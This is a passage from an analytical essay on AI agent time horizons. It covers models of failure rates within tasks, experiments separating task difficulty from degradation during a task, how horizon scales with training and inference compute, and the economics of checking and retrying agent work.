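A mixture of easy and hard tasks gives the same pattern even if the failure rate within each task is constant, because the long tasks that an agent completes are mostly easy ones. If each task has its own constant failure rate, and the rates follow an exponential distribution across tasks with a mean of one failure per 320 minutes, the result is exactly the log-logistic curve in the table.

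Ord had suggested in a footnote to his original essay that the failure rate might be constant within every task even if the combined results don't show it. This possibility weakens the case for his later change of mind. Zhao simulated tasks with constant failure rates and widely varying difficulty, then fitted a Weibull curve to the results. The estimated shape was 0.53, lower than the 0.6 that Ord had found convincing. Zhao also proves that when tasks vary in difficulty, a fitted shape below 1 is compatible with a failure rate that falls, stays constant or rises within each task.

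Two features of METR's measurements could lower the shape parameter further. First, Nguyen and Fithian found a flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes, over which the failure rate per human minute appears to drop sharply, whatever happens inside a task. Second, METR estimates that only about 80% of its estimated task lengths are within a factor of four of the true length. If some tasks listed as short are really long, and vice versa, success will seem to depend less on length than it does.

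### What repeated runs can reveal

Zhao used METR's repeated runs of each task to separate differences in failure rate between tasks from changes in the rate during a task. If an agent's failure rate on a task is constant, it is exactly as likely to succeed in both of two runs of a one-hour task as in one run of a two-hour task of the same difficulty. If the rate falls as the work goes on, the agent is more likely to succeed at the two-hour task, because it goes through the risky opening only once, and if the rate rises, it is more likely to succeed in both one-hour runs.

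In general, the chance that two runs both succeed equals the chance that one run succeeds on a task 2^(1/*k*) times as long, where *k* is the shape within a task. Zhao applied this to the run-by-run data from both versions of METR's suite and found no evidence of a falling failure rate in any of the main analyses. For leading models on the newer suite, two successes were typically about as likely as one success on a task 1.4 times as long, which suggests a rising rate.

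The evidence for a rising rate is fragile. Nine of the ten leading models on the newer suite showed a rising rate in the main analysis, but none did when Zhao used only the tasks that METR had timed people doing. The method also assumes that runs of the same task are independent after accounting for the task's difficulty, and Zhao had too little data to check this well. Zhao notes that an anonymous analysis of METR's data independently reached a similar result.

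The failure rate can also rise without the agent deteriorating. If part of a task requires a skill the agent lacks, every run will fail there, so any two runs will have the same outcome. Zhao's method would then indicate a very steep rise, even though the agent worked perfectly until it reached that part. Missing skills could explain much of the result, since GPT-5 failed every run of many tasks near its horizon.

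### Longer tasks may also be harder from the start

Reading any of these curves as a record of what happens during a task also requires assuming that the first hour of a two-hour task is as hard as a one-hour task. But a longer software task may involve more code to read and more instructions to keep in mind from the first minute. Its lower success rate would then be partly due to this added difficulty rather than to the extra time in which something can go wrong.

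Zhao tested whether the failure rate is constant using a chain of simple arithmetic steps. The model received a starting number and two lists of numbers. At each step, it had to multiply its last result by a number from one list and add a number from the other. Each 24-step task was the first half of a 48-step task. The thinking model Qwen3-8B attempted 100 tasks eight times at each length. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended there, but in 573 of 800 when the task continued to step 48.

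In a second set of tasks, run with the settings the model's developers recommend, the failure rate over steps 19 to 24 was 1.8% in the short version and 13.4% in the long one, even though those steps were identical. Most of the difference seems to have come from the longer lists in the prompt, which added only 144 tokens. Another model, gpt-oss-20b, also did worse on the first half of a longer task, and the lists accounted for about half of that effect.

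In the long tasks, Qwen3-8B failed much more often in the second half than in the first. In the first experiment, the share of runs with all 48 steps correct was about 50 percentage points below what a constant failure rate would have given. When Zhao gave the model steps 25 to 48 as a new task, starting from the correct intermediate result, its error rate fell back to about that of a short task. This agrees with the results of Meyerson and colleagues, who succeeded at the Tower of Hanoi with a separate request for each move.

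The results come from two open models doing arithmetic, so they do not show that agents also become less reliable during practical work. On real tasks, agents' failure rate may well fall over time, since *Failure as a Process* found that coding agents made their decisive mistakes early. METR's horizon curves would look much the same whether the rate rose or fell.

Benchmark designers could settle the question fairly easily. Zhao recommends building tasks of different lengths that begin the same way and recording whether each run is still correct at a fixed checkpoint. For example, a coding benchmark might ask an agent to repair a program, and in a longer version ask it to repair the same program and then add a feature. If the repair fails more often in the longer version, the task's length is making the repair harder.

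### Why would the failure rate keep falling?

In Ord's model, time horizons grow because failure rates fall, but the model does not explain why those rates should keep falling.

One possible explanation is that longer tasks draw more subtasks from a large common pool. The failure rate would then reflect the share of the pool that an agent cannot yet handle, and training on more examples reduces that share. In machine learning, errors often fall as a power of the amount of data, and developers have increased their data roughly exponentially, so the failure rate would fall exponentially over time.

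If, for example, the share of subtasks an agent cannot handle is inversely proportional to the square root of the amount of data, a hundred times as much data would cut the failure rate to a tenth and make the horizon ten times as long. If developers increased their data tenfold every year, the horizon would grow 3.2-fold a year, not far from METR's long-run trend. If they could only quadruple it each year, the horizon would only double each year. This hypothesis fits the trend but is untested, because nobody has measured the exponent for METR's tasks or worked out how to count the relevant data.

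It also gives the failure rate a different meaning from the one in Sinha and colleagues' argument. A 320-minute half-life implies a failure rate of about 0.2% per human minute. In their argument, an agent that knows how to do everything in the task would slip at that rate, whereas here one subtask in several hundred would be beyond the agent. GPT-5's results near its horizon suggest that both kinds of failure contribute, and more accurate execution would remove only the slips.

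## Diminishing returns to what? Compute, cost and the value of longer tasks

Returns diminish when each extra unit of an input adds less output than the one before, so whether they diminish can depend on which input and output are measured. Sinha and colleagues discuss three outputs: test loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, accuracy on short tasks, and the length of task a model can complete. They also use two inputs. They ask whether more spending on computing power is justified, but their evidence of fast growth includes METR's doubling times, which measure progress per month. A steady doubling time shows that progress has not slowed over the years, but an investor also needs to know how much more each doubling cost than the last.

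Sinha and colleagues accept that accuracy per step shows "genuine diminishing returns", but they consider it an illusion to conclude that the benefits must be shrinking too. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, doubts that existing measures can settle such questions. A forecaster who calls progress exponential or stalled needs a scale on which each extra unit means the same amount of improvement, just as each degree Celsius means the same increase in temperature. Lewis argues that AI capability has no such scale.

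### How much compute a longer task takes

Suppose that the error rate per step, *ε*, falls as a power of the compute *C* (the total amount of calculation) used to train a model, so that *ε* = *k*/*C*ᵃ, where *k* and *a* are constants. Since the horizon is about 0.693/*ε*, it is about 0.693*C*ᵃ/*k* and grows as the same power of compute. Doubling the horizon therefore takes 2^(1/*a*) times as much compute, or about ten times as much if *a* is 0.3.

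| Training compute | Error rate per step | Horizon at 50% | Steps gained per extra unit of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 69 | |
| 10 | 0.5% | 138 | 7.7 |
| 100 | 0.25% | 277 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 0.125% | 554 | 0.3 |

A developer who increased compute tenfold every year would double the horizon every year, which is exponential growth. But each extra unit of compute would add about a fifth as many steps as in the year before. For any *a* below 1, returns to compute diminish whether the output is accuracy or task length, although they look much better when measured by task length. Twice the compute gives twice the length only if *a* is 1.

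Two recent estimates of the exponent are far apart. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) starts from test loss. If a model has to get every token of an answer right, its chance of an error is roughly the number of tokens multiplied by the reducible loss, which is the part of the loss that a better model could remove. Halving the error rate therefore requires halving the reducible loss. Under the Chinchilla scaling law, a formula fitted in 2022 to relate loss to model size and data, this takes about 90 times the compute.

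Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Each family's developers trained its models in much the same way, so the differences between those models should come mostly from compute. Time horizons grew as roughly the 0.45 power of training compute, over about four orders of magnitude.

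| Exponent | Compute needed for twice the length | Compute needed for ten times the length |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 (from test loss) | 90 times | 3 million times |
| 0.3 (example above) | 10 times | 2,200 times |
| 0.45 (from time horizons) | 4.6 times | 160 times |
| 1 (proportional) | 2 times | 10 times |

The two estimates are compatible if the per-step error rate is roughly proportional to the cube of the loss, or if larger models also do better for other reasons, such as recovering from more mistakes. There is little direct evidence for either explanation. The higher exponent is more relevant because it comes from task lengths, but it is uncertain. Whitfill and colleagues calculated most of the horizons from scores on other benchmarks, and measured those of the Llama models less carefully than METR usually does. They also saw some levelling off among the largest models, though less after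 they adjusted for how efficiently the developers had used their compute.

### Why the trend has been faster than this

Whitfill and colleagues cite an estimate that the training compute of leading models grows four- to fivefold a year. With an exponent of 0.45, that growth would about double the horizon each year, but the horizon more than tripled. They attribute the rest to better algorithms. To account for the trend, these would have to make the same compute about 3.5 times as effective each year, although the error range runs from 2 to 37 times.

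Researchers find better algorithms partly by running experiments, which also take compute. Whitfill and colleagues therefore estimated all the compute that OpenAI used for research and training from 2018 to 2025, and found that it grew at nearly the same rate as the horizons of the company's models. Returns did not diminish relative to this total, and returns per dollar rose because chips became cheaper for the same amount of calculation. But this comparison counts the effects of everything else that improved in those years, including ideas from OpenAI's own staff and from other companies, as effects of compute.

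Their forecasts depend heavily on how fast spending grows. They assume that compute for experiments, not the supply of researchers, limits the discovery of better algorithms, so AI doing the research on fixed hardware could not bring a period of rapid improvement. Halving the growth rate of compute then halves the growth rate of the horizon. Using OpenAI's projections, in which growth slows after about 2028, they expect a one-month horizon at 50% success in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% success the delay is seven years. If the levelling off among large models is real, the delays are longer. They started from a seven-month doubling time, and METR has since measured faster growth, so the dates may be too late even if the relationship between compute and horizon growth is right.

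The faster growth may depend on increases in reinforcement learning compute that cannot continue at the same rate. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* predicts that the pace will slow once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of compute spending. While that share is small, a developer can multiply it many times over without greatly increasing the total bill. After that, multiplying it further would raise the total bill substantially. Ord has argued, according to *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, that reinforcement learning scales much worse than the earlier stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.

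### What it costs to run an agent for longer

Training is only part of the cost, since a developer pays for it once and users pay for every run. In his December 2025 essay *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord asked whether agents are completing longer tasks only because METR lets them spend more. Using a METR chart of horizon against spending, he divided the cost of reaching each horizon by its length to get a price per hour of human work.

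The agents' lowest hourly costs ranged from 40 cents, for Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to $40, for o3. A human software engineer cost $120 an hour. But hourly costs rose steeply as each agent approached its limit. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour for tasks of 45 minutes and $120 an hour for tasks of two hours, and o3 reached $350 an hour at its full horizon of an hour and a half. Models with longer horizons also tended to cost more per hour. Ord called this "moderate evidence" that hourly costs are rising exponentially. If so, METR's chart would increasingly show what agents can do regardless of cost.

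Ord acknowledges that his chart covered few models, that he did not plot cost against release date, and that the OpenAI prices seem to have been estimates based on an older and expensive model. Dividing the budget by the time horizon may also overstate the hourly cost. METR fits its curve to tasks of all lengths, so a two-hour horizon depends partly on successes at tasks of four or eight hours, which need the largest budgets. Dividing such a budget by two hours gives a higher hourly cost than the agent spends on a typical two-hour task.

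A different measurement gives less cause for concern. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), looked for the successful run that used the fewest tokens on each of 211 software tasks from METR and 78 of AISI's own cybersecurity tasks. The tokens needed rose in proportion to the time a person takes, raised to a power between 0.7 and 1.0. At 0.7, a task ten times as long needs five times the tokens, so the tokens per human hour halve, and at 1.0 they stay the same. AISI also gives a rough illustration of thousands of tokens for a minute's work, millions for an hour's and billions for a week's. Read literally, those figures are hard to reconcile with the fit, because they imply that long tasks need far more tokens per hour. The fit is probably the better guide, but it covers only tasks that some agent solved and leaves out the tokens used in failed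 runs.

AISI's results support Ord on another point. Raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task lifted the best models' 80% horizon on cybersecurity tasks from about two hours to 14. The horizon grew about sevenfold for a twentyfold increase in the token limit, so a single model's returns to extra tokens diminished. Newer models also made better use of the extra tokens, and the growth trend over the past year was about 60% steeper at the higher limit. Part of the measured growth in task length therefore depends on how much the tester is willing to spend. For this reason, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) recommends reporting a model's capability as a function of the compute it may use during a run.

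The higher token limit was not expensive in dollars, though. In an earlier set of runs with a limit of 50 million tokens, AISI spent an average of about $10 per run and at most $60. At Ord's rate of $120 an hour, 14 hours of human work would cost $1,680. Unless the newer models cost far more per token, even the most expensive run would cost about 4% of that. For this kind of work, reliability seems to limit the use of agents more than price does.

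Using more compute per run is also a poor substitute for training a better model. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* estimates that a model trained with a tenth of the compute needs about 25 times as much compute per run to match the original, and that adding more eventually stops improving its performance.

### Is a longer task worth more?

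Sinha and colleagues base their case for further investment on a comparison with wages, which suggests that longer tasks are worth more. METR was more cautious when it introduced its measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. It noted that the agents of early 2025 could not reliably do even fairly low-skilled computer work, such as that of a remote executive assistant, and called the link between capability and real-world impact unclear.

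A horizon at 50% success is of little use to someone who can't afford failures, and horizons at higher success rates are much shorter. Naam's figures imply that OpenAI's agents had an 80% horizon of only about 12 minutes on the company's internal research work. But an unreliable agent can still save money if somebody can tell cheaply whether it has succeeded. Suppose an employer lets an agent try a task, checks the result, and gives the task to a person if the agent has failed. This is cheaper than starting with the person whenever

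cost of the run + cost of the check < chance of success × cost of the person.

Paying a person to do a two-hour task costs $240 at Ord's rate. If an agent's run costs $10 and succeeds half the time, the employer saves money as long as checking the result takes less than 55 minutes. An agent that succeeds only 10% of the time is still worth trying if the check takes less than seven minutes. A programmer with good automatic tests can often check the work that quickly, but a lawyer who has to reread every case behind an opinion probably can't. The calculation holds only if the check catches every failure and a failed attempt does no damage, so it does not apply to bank transfers.

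AI companies already seem to use agents in this way. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents complete 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, and that some researchers spend as much as $23,000 a day on coding agents, which would pay about 24 engineers for an eight-hour day. People who spend so much on agents that often fail presumably think the successes are worth the money, although a company that sells AI may count the cost of its own computers differently than a customer would.

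Retrying until an agent succeeds works less well as tasks get longer. *Agent economics* combines Ord's half-life model with the cost of running agents. An agent with a half-life of *h* needs 2^(*t*/*h*) attempts on average to complete a task of length *t*, so its cost per success grows exponentially, while a person's grows in proportion to *t*. If each attempt costs 1/32 of what a person would, the two break even on tasks five half-lives long. Halving the price of an attempt adds only one half-life to this break-even length, while doubling the agent's half-life doubles it. Reliability therefore matters far more than price for very long tasks. The break-even length may be shorter in practice, because an agent that fails a task once usually fails it again.

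That limit applies only if the agent has to start over after every failure. If a person can split the task into pieces and check each one, only the failed piece has to be redone, and the total cost grows roughly in proportion to the task's length. An employer might then have little need for agents that can work through long tasks. But splitting takes human time. Suppose a person needs 20 minutes per piece to write the instructions and check the result. If a 12-hour job is split into one-hour pieces, the person spends four hours on it. Two-hour pieces reduce that to two hours, four-hour pieces to one hour, and giving the agent the whole job at once to 20 minutes.

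So a longer horizon has value even for work that people can divide. But the first doubling saves two hours, the second saves one, and further doublings save nothing once the agent can do the whole job. If longer pieces also take longer to check, the savings are smaller. Returns diminish here even if we measure output by task length, unless longer horizons also make it possible to do work that nobody could divide.

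Fogelson and colleagues make a similar point with two software engineers, who could be using the same agents on the same code. One checks an agent's code every few hours and wants it to be right each time. Because accuracy cannot exceed 100%, this engineer will eventually see little difference between the most expensive model and a cheap one, so the diminishing returns are real in this case. The other engineer wants to hand over increasingly long tasks at an acceptable error rate and will keep benefiting from larger models.

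Wages are also an imperfect guide to what a task is worth. They show what an employer has to pay for an hour of work, but an hour spent finding the fault that has stopped a factory is worth far more than an hour spent tidying a spreadsheet. A contributor to *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* objects to the assumption that a task twice as long is exactly twice as valuable, which implies that doubling the length could never justify more than doubling the cost. This assumption could understate or overstate the value of longer tasks. Work that takes weeks of continuous attention may be scarce and valuable, but if agents become able to do it cheaply, its price will probably fall.

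A more direct approach is to measure how much human time a better model saves. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours each to make a training program run faster, with help from either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match the others' eight-hour results, a 1.8-fold speed-up. This was a pilot with a single task, but an employer could weigh the 3.6 hours saved against the newer model's price, which is not possible with a time horizon.
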